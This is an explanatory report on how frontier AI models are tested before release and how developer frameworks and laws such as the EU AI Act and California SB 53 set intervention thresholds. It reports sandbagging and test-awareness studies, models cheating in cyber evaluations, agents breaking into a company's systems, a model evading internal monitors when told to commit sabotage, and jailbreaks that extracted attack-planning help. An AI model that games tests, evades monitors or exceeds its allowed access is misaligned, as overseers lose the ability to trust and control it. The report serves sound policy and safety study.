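# Testing frontier AI models before deployment to decide when authorities should intervene

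## What is tested before release, and where an authority could act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Examples from April 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Pre-deployment testing means examining such a model before anyone outside the developer can use it. The developer does most of this testing, and government institutes and independent research organisations do some. The findings influence whether the developer releases the model, to whom, and with what protections. Many proposals would also have a public authority act when a test result crosses a set threshold. No test directly measures danger to the public, so any such threshold relies on several inferences from what the model did during testing.

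### Origins in 2023 and 2024

The idea of tying official action to test results took shape when models were far weaker, and its founding documents are now more useful as history than as guidance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation by companies would probably not be enough. It said that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that a widely used model is hard to protect from misuse, and that models can spread quickly. It called for safety standards, reporting duties to show regulators what companies are developing, and enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to deploy a model and possibly to develop one. The paper also admitted that nobody knew where the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" should fall, and that its own definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulators to use.

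The UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The document described practices that developers could adopt but mandated none of them. It said a usable threshold requires observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It suggested that developers prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the agreed protections were ready. It also expressed doubt that the young science of AI evaluation could produce tests reliable enough to detect every identified risk. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, also covered how to define thresholds, among other topics.

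### Who does the testing

Developers can test a model from early in its training, and much of the testing still happens inside their companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). The company that stands to profit from a release therefore also produces much of the evidence on whether it is safe.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 models. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it works both before and after deployment, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Its access depends on goodwill and politics. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report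 summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. Its parent institute, NIST, announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. An authority that wanted to suspend a model based on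 the centre's findings would currently have to defend tests that the public cannot read.

Independent evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures the autonomous abilities of AI models, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests biological knowledge. They get deep access, but on the developer's terms. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could read the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version alongside the final one. It also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. Evaluators also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects dates from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5,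 and UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. OpenAI has since widened access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside it, in some cases on models still in training.

### Capability, safeguard and conduct tests

Testing before release covers three separate things: what a model can do, how well its protections hold, and what it tends to do. A set-up that suits a test of one can spoil a test of another.

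A capability test measures what a model can do when testers make it try. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gives outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of its models both with and without safety mitigations. With the mitigations on, a refusal can look the same in the results as a genuine failure. Capability tests vary widely in cost and realism, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the range in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The cheapest approach compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think most people would need to cause severe harm but lack, such as practical laboratory work in the case of biological weapons. A threat simulation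 runs a large part of an attack from start to finish, either with the model acting alone or with novices, only some of whom have the model.

In a safeguard test, the refusals, filters and monitoring stay on while testers try to get round them, usually with a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. Yet the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got usable attack-planning information from the released versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in under 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, though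 the office agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. A rule based only on whether someone can break the safeguards would apparently catch every model on the market. A useful threshold would have to be based on the effort required, for instance in hours of expert work.

A conduct test examines what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developer to train the knowledge out of it. Apollo then checked whether the model would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples and in none of the samples from the comparison condition. If a model behaves well while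 it suspects a test, that is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

### From a score to an official decision

UK AISI has built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. One version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Before an authority can act on this result, it has to decide what ability the score shows, what harm that ability is likely to cause, whether the harm crosses a threshold, and what action crossing it would justify.

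Ten attempts is a small sample, so the gap between three successes and six could be luck. Six successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. The later version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, the AI Security Institute reported. This is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before. OpenAI cites work by the institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. A score under a fixed budget may therefore understate a model's ability. A score may also overstate ability, because a model that finds a shortcut can get credit for work it has not done. In July 2026 the institute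 reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If reviewers have ruled out cheating in these runs, the authority can fairly conclude that the model can often carry out a long attack of this kind unaided, given instructions, network access and enough computing time.

Causing real harm takes more than succeeding in these simulations. The simulated networks are small, and the attacker starts with access already gained. As The Decoder noted, they have no active defenders or security tools, and tripping an alarm has no consequences. The attacker can therefore retry after failing. If attempts are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). That calculation does not apply against a real security team, which may stop the attacker after one failed attempt. UK AISI accordingly limited its claim to "small,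 weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" that an attacker has already entered. To estimate harm, the authority would also need to know how many such systems exist, how many criminals would use the model, how often they get in, what a breach costs, and how much they could already do with other tools. Testing the model does not provide those figures. The Frontier Model Forum lists similar variables and acknowledges that there is no agreed method for turning simulation results into estimates of real-world risk.

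If the authority still settles on an estimate and finds the added harm unacceptable, it must write a rule for models it has not seen. A threshold of "any complete run of The Last Ones" would cover both versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A threshold of "more than half of all runs" would cover only the later Mythos version, and with ten attempts that result would depend heavily on chance. A threshold of success against a defended network would cover none of them on this evidence, since the simulation had no defenders. The authority cannot choose among these thresholds from the scores alone, because the choice depends on how much harm it will accept and whether it would rather stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The two Mythos versions also share a name, so a rule requiring one test per named model could have missed the improvement.

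Crossing the line does not determine the response either. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave early access to large technology, security and financial organisations and to maintainers of critical software, so that they could secure that software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but was launched differently. An authority would also have to ask what a restriction would achieve. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap persists, holding back one model gives defenders little more than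 a few months to repair their systems.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The common types of threshold sit at different points along this chain. The definitions below follow the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A compute threshold is a cutoff in the number of computing operations used to train a model. An authority can apply it without any test, even to a model that does not exist yet. So far, models trained with more computing have tended to be more capable, but better algorithms let smaller models catch up, so the threshold can miss a dangerous small model and include a harmless large one. The forum regards it as an initial filter at best, and some laws already use it that way.

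A capability threshold is a specified level of what a model can do. For cyber risk, it might be "can complete a multi-step attack on an undefended corporate network without human help". Whoever sets the threshold has to reason about the potential harm in advance, and the threshold doesn't account for who will have access to the model or which safeguards will be in place. This is the most common type of threshold in developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies linking capability thresholds to safeguards. The forum, whose members are the companies that would have to comply with the threshold, calls this type an effective compromise.

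A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what an authority cares about. An example is a maximum yearly probability of a cyberattack that costs more than a stated sum. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has a short historical record and may fail in new ways, so two competent analysts could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the threshold.

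The forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from a list of intolerable outcomes. A model crosses the threshold if it would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that adds nothing to what existing models offer would pass, even if all of them are very dangerous. The test therefore measures marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, and that baseline rises with each release.

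### Intervention points and possible actions

An authority need not wait for the launch date. The evidence available and the useful actions change over a model's life.

| Stage | What an authority could know | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing, tests of earlier models, forecasts | Demand information; require a security plan or a licence |
| During training | Scores of intermediate versions | Require further tests; order a pause |
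| Internal deployment | Fuller capability and conduct tests, incidents at the developer | Impose security and monitoring conditions; restrict internal use |
| Limited release | Outside testers' results, experience of selected users | Decide who may have access; require tests before wider release |
| General release | The full set of pre-deployment tests, including safeguard tests | Attach conditions; delay or refuse release |
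| After release | Misuse, new jailbreaks, better ways of drawing out ability | Require repairs or new tests; restrict or suspend |

The early stages matter because a trained model can do damage without being released. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that it might leak, be stolen, or cause harm during internal deployment (the developer's own use). Early evidence is weaker, though, because intermediate versions differ from the final model, and the Frontier Model Forum says that techniques for extrapolating from one to the other are not yet reliable. Late evidence also becomes outdated, since users find better prompts and tools within months of a launch. For open-weight models, few of the options in the last row of the table remain, because an authority can order a company to stop offering a model but cannot recall existing copies.

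An authority's possible actions run from mild to severe, and the severe ones need better evidence because mistakes do more harm. A compute figure alone can justify a demand for information, since an unnecessary demand wastes little more than staff time. An order for more tests suits a result near the threshold. If The Last Ones were run 50 times and the model succeeded in 30, the plausible range for its true success rate would shrink from 26–88% to roughly 45–74%. Conditions, such as limiting access to vetted users, require evidence about safeguards as well as ability. A delay requires some reason to expect that the time will be used, for example by defenders fixing the flaws the model can find. Anderljung and colleagues thought that deployment with appropriate safeguards, a course between free release and none, would often be right. Suspending a model already in use also takes it away from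 people who depend on it, including defenders, and a score of 6 in 10 on an undefended network would be thin evidence for doing that.

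## Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Several developers already apply written thresholds to their own models, so their safety frameworks and system cards are the best record of what happens when a test result reaches a threshold set in advance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve companies with a published framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

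### The wording of the main thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability, with two levels in each. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level poses a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development. In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and a hardened system is one with strong protections.

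| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
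| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

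OpenAI connects these descriptions to tests through "indicative thresholds", scores that it chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs the scores with any other evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from a committee of the board, and no outside body has a vote.

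How these thresholds apply depends heavily on how words like "meaningful", "reasonably" and "many" are read. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collected complaints that developers defined their thresholds too loosely for them to work as triggers. One example was "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which two reasonable observers could interpret differently. The 2025 wording is tighter because it specifies who receives the help and which tools to compare it with, but it still uses "meaningful". The comparison is with a fixed 2021 baseline, which does not rise with each release as the baseline in a test of marginal risk does. The required safeguards can still be lowered if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI allows itself to do this provided that it announces the change,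 judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and remains more protective than the competitor.

Google DeepMind's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Stelling and colleagues found that no other company covered all four, but that Google DeepMind relied heavily on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

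That twofold threshold is lower than OpenAI's fivefold one, but both make it hard to act early. Four months at five times the 2024 pace would already amount to 20 months of progress, and OpenAI itself calls this measure a lagging indicator. Faster progress may also have other causes, such as a larger computing budget, so somebody has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without the AI. Tests can give an earlier hint. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, look for 41 real bugs that had taken its own researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78%, below the company's indicative threshold for High. But debugging is only one part of research, and a debugging score can't be converted directly into a rate of progress.

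### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI was preparing for its models to reach its High level in cybersecurity before any of them did. Their score on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company then began to plan as though each new model could be High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

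OpenAI first applied the "high" label on 5 February 2026, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) quoted this caveat alongside a less guarded post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called the model "our first model that hits 'high'".

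OpenAI used three tests to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold for cyber capability. It had reviewed past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that the attackers always needed to find advanced exploits, run an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. It tested for these skills with professional capture-the-flag challenges, a simulated network, and CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI said that passing them was necessary but not sufficient for High, because the challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders.

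OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, that model scored 87% and the new one 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be luck. The simulated network may have separated the two models more clearly. But an authority that suspended models based on CVE-Bench alone would be suspending one model and allowing the other despite nearly identical scores.

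Six months later OpenAI took the same position one level up, announcing on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model then still in development. It based this on a few days of preliminary internal tests and the views of experts. OpenAI tightened access to the model, monitored its use as an agent and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

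The threshold was only partly responsible for the slowdown. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some frontier training to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The finding of 7 August did lead directly to the extra monitoring of every Astra run with tools.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dropped the wording "cannot rule out" and declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had retired two of its tests for High, the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, because models scored too well for the results to be informative. A replacement, ExploitBench, had a similar problem. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different, publicly known one.

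The strongest evidence came from tests by OpenAI's security experts, who gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and watched without helping. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

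Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its top category. The two sets of results may differ because the teams allowed different amounts of time and computing, or because they define "hardened" differently. Together, the results are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws on its own. It is still a matter of judgement whether it can do so in "many" hardened critical systems, at "all severity levels", and a company contesting an official order in court would probably start by disputing those terms.

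### What OpenAI did at the Critical line

Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It began the release on 3 September.

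This may have been consistent with the rule, since OpenAI had described many of the safeguards during August. An outsider can't easily check, because OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided when it had met it. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work, and in September it judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

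"Sufficiently" is as hard to define as "many". Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters back up the refusals. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. There is no written pass mark for judging any of these facts. The capability thresholds also don't cover every reason to hold a model back. OpenAI later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behavior in internal tests.

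### "Cannot rule out" and the burden of proof

An ordinary threshold triggers action only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, whereas a "cannot rule out" threshold triggers action unless someone has shown that it is not. The choice of rule therefore decides what happens to every model in the wide range of cases where neither has been shown.

If a High model must pass all three of OpenAI's tests for High, failing any of them rules the level out, but passing them all does not prove that a model is High. Suppose that analysts give a model a 20% chance of being High before testing, that a High model always passes, and that a lesser model passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is High is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45%. If models improve until 90% of lesser models also pass, that chance is only about 22%, barely higher than before testing. A rule that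 requires action whenever High cannot be ruled out applies in both cases, and it will come to apply to every new model as the tests become too easy.

OpenAI also builds precaution into its scoring by counting a refusal as a correct answer in its biological tests, so that safety training cannot hide what a model knows. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% before this adjustment and 90% after it. The indicative threshold was 80%, so counting refusals as correct put Astra over it. The company treats Astra as High in biology because it exceeded the threshold on three of four tests. In cybersecurity in February, failing one of the three tests would have kept a model below High. Either approach is defensible, but an authority using "High" in a rule would also have to specify how many test thresholds a model must exceed and how to count refusals.

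There are good reasons to act on uncertain evidence. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Safeguards take weeks to build, so a developer that waits for proof of danger may have none ready by then. The developer also knows far more about the model than anyone else, so it is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence that the model is safe.

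The objection is that nobody can prove a model lacks an ability, so testing under a rule that demands such proof could continue indefinitely. The rule also has drawbacks even when the model is harmless. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Those affected include defenders who need the model to find flaws in their own systems.

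A measure that costs C and would prevent harm worth H if the model proved dangerous is worth taking when the probability of danger exceeds C ÷ H. Extra monitoring that costs $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm is justified above a probability of 0.5%. A suspension that costs $5 billion and would prevent the same harm is justified only above 50%. A developer's conclusion that it "cannot rule out" danger can therefore support notification, further tests and tighter security, but it is a weak basis for withdrawing a model from users. A duty to notify an authority of that conclusion would have given the authority 27 days' notice before Astra's release.

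### Anthropic's two lines for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic found that its models had reached CB-1, which concerns known kinds of weapon, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below CB-2.

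The two statements are compatible, because a well-funded group might save months of work on a known agent with the model's help and still be unable to create a new one. Whether an authority's rule would cover such a model therefore depends almost entirely on its wording. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 would have crossed a threshold of "significant help to any hostile group" but, in Anthropic's judgement, not one of "enables novel weapons". Anthropic was assessing its own product against the threshold where an error would have the worst consequences.

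OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra, and there it did accept negative results as enough. Astra did not cross the indicative threshold on any of OpenAI's four current tests for Critical ability in biology. In one, it predicted how well variants of a virus shell would assemble and scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set the thresholds for the other three partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and wrote for each that choosing a threshold was difficult. The tests measure performance on harmless stand-ins for weapons work, so it is not known how the gap between 0.528 and 0.600 relates to danger.

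### How far the frameworks bind

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. They marked "we may consider" lower than "we will". One researcher scored each group, and then two others checked the scores for consistency.

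| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The totals are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard. The last row is more informative, because it shows that a company could score three times the median just by copying what its competitors had already written. Even then, its weakest area would be risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

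The grades measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company with a thin document scores lower than a careless one with a detailed document. The study does not assess whether thresholds are in the right place, and another team might have scored some passages differently. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. These limitations do not undermine the most important finding for an authority, which is that the wording of these documents, on which some laws now rely, often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

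xAI provides a blunt example. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder case, because the company had the highest score in the study. The researchers graded version 2.2, from May 2025. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and centers on safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and assessments called Risk Reports. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

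A pause by Anthropic now depends partly on how close its competitors are, which no test of Anthropic's model can establish. The condition is defensible because, if the most cautious developer stops alone, the others carry on and the public may end up no safer. The old threshold was least reliable in the situation it was meant for, since the company could remove the commitment as soon as keeping it became burdensome.

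OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a self-set threshold can still change what a company does. The threshold led to tighter security, costly monitoring and some delay. But neither company's threshold could make its competitors follow the same rule, and that is the one part of the problem that an authority is better placed to solve.

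## Thresholds in laws, orders and bills

Governments, unlike any single developer, can hold every company to the same threshold, but so far they have mostly avoided tying that threshold to a test. The laws in force in Europe and California identify the models they cover mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, and they penalise companies for failing to assess risks, publish plans or report incidents. The United States has one official threshold based on a pre-deployment test, a classified benchmark of hacking ability, but a company has no legal duty to act when its model crosses it.

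### The official triggers compared

The table shows the main instruments as of November 2026. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency for signals intelligence and the security of military networks.

| Instrument | Measure | Measured by | What follows | Decided by | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
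| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, then the model's risks | Developer; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | Duties to test and reduce risks; possible restriction or recall | European Commission | Yes; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 operations; revenue | Developer | Publication and incident reports; fines for breaches | State attorney general and courts | Yes, since January 2026 |
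| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Developer | Similar to California | State authorities | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Developer, with independent auditors | Similar, plus audits | State authorities | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| UK voluntary testing | Abilities and safeguards | UK AISI | Advice to the developer | Developer | Running, without a statute |
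| US Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | NSA and other agencies | A label; voluntary government access for up to 30 days | NSA director for the label, developer for access | Yes, since June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, revenue and spending; "imminent catastrophic risk" | Developer, licensed auditors, Commerce Department | Suspension or restriction | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | No; a House bill |
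| American AI Security Act | Ability to assist cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks | NSA | Release depends on following the NSA's recommendations | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | No; a House bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk above a harm figure | Registered evaluators, Commerce Department | Suspension | Federal judge | No; a draft shown to lawmakers |
| Joint Commitment | Whether a company's controls work | Internal team and outside auditor | The company fixes the problem | Company, overseen by its board | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

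Of these, only the UK programme, the executive order and the American AI Security Act centre on a government test of the model. UK AISI cannot stop a release whatever it finds, the order attaches no duty to its label, and the Act is still a bill. Under the others, tests matter indirectly, because a regulator or auditor would naturally use them to judge a risk. But a company could break California's law without anyone having tested its model. It could also comply while releasing a model with alarming test results, as long as its own published framework allowed the release and it reported the results honestly.

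### Compute as a legal trigger

A company can estimate before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold. It multiplies the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the European threshold and far below the American one, which is ten times the European. Under the EU's Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission may learn of the model before it is finished and ready to test.

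If better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after about 3.3 years and falls below the American threshold. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, which brings more small companies over the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses only the second problem. It would allow a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold, and can also designate a particular model that falls below it.

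The FRONTIER Act adds tests of company size. It would require continuous assessment by a licensed outside body only for "very large" developers, which are those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argued that this would spare start-ups and target "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a newcomer that had raised and spent $15 billion and earned only $1 billion would avoid the assessments, however capable its model.

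### How Europe gets from compute to a recall

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and test results could support this. Unless the argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

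The Act does not specify which test result makes a model too dangerous. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply, leaves that decision largely to the developer. Signatories must write "risk acceptance criteria" that set tiers of measurable model capabilities for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. At least one tier must be beyond what their models have reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin, and they can proceed with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. A developer can build these criteria on the thresholds it already has, so words like OpenAI's "meaningful" and "many" can become part of a legal regime in which a regulator can challenge them.

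The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which is the strongest power over a model in any law now in force. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need approval to release a model, and the Act doesn't specify a test result that would justify restricting, withdrawing or recalling one. A court reviewing a recall would therefore have to decide what was "necessary" without a number to compare the evidence with.

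### The state laws and their harm figure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives nobody the power to stop a model's release. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model when it is released. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

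The reasoning for such a light law comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor convened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes the problem it addresses as an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. The law therefore lets developers design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies a way to check. On this view, a frontier AI law should first produce the information needed to set a later threshold. The arrangements for checking are less developed, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

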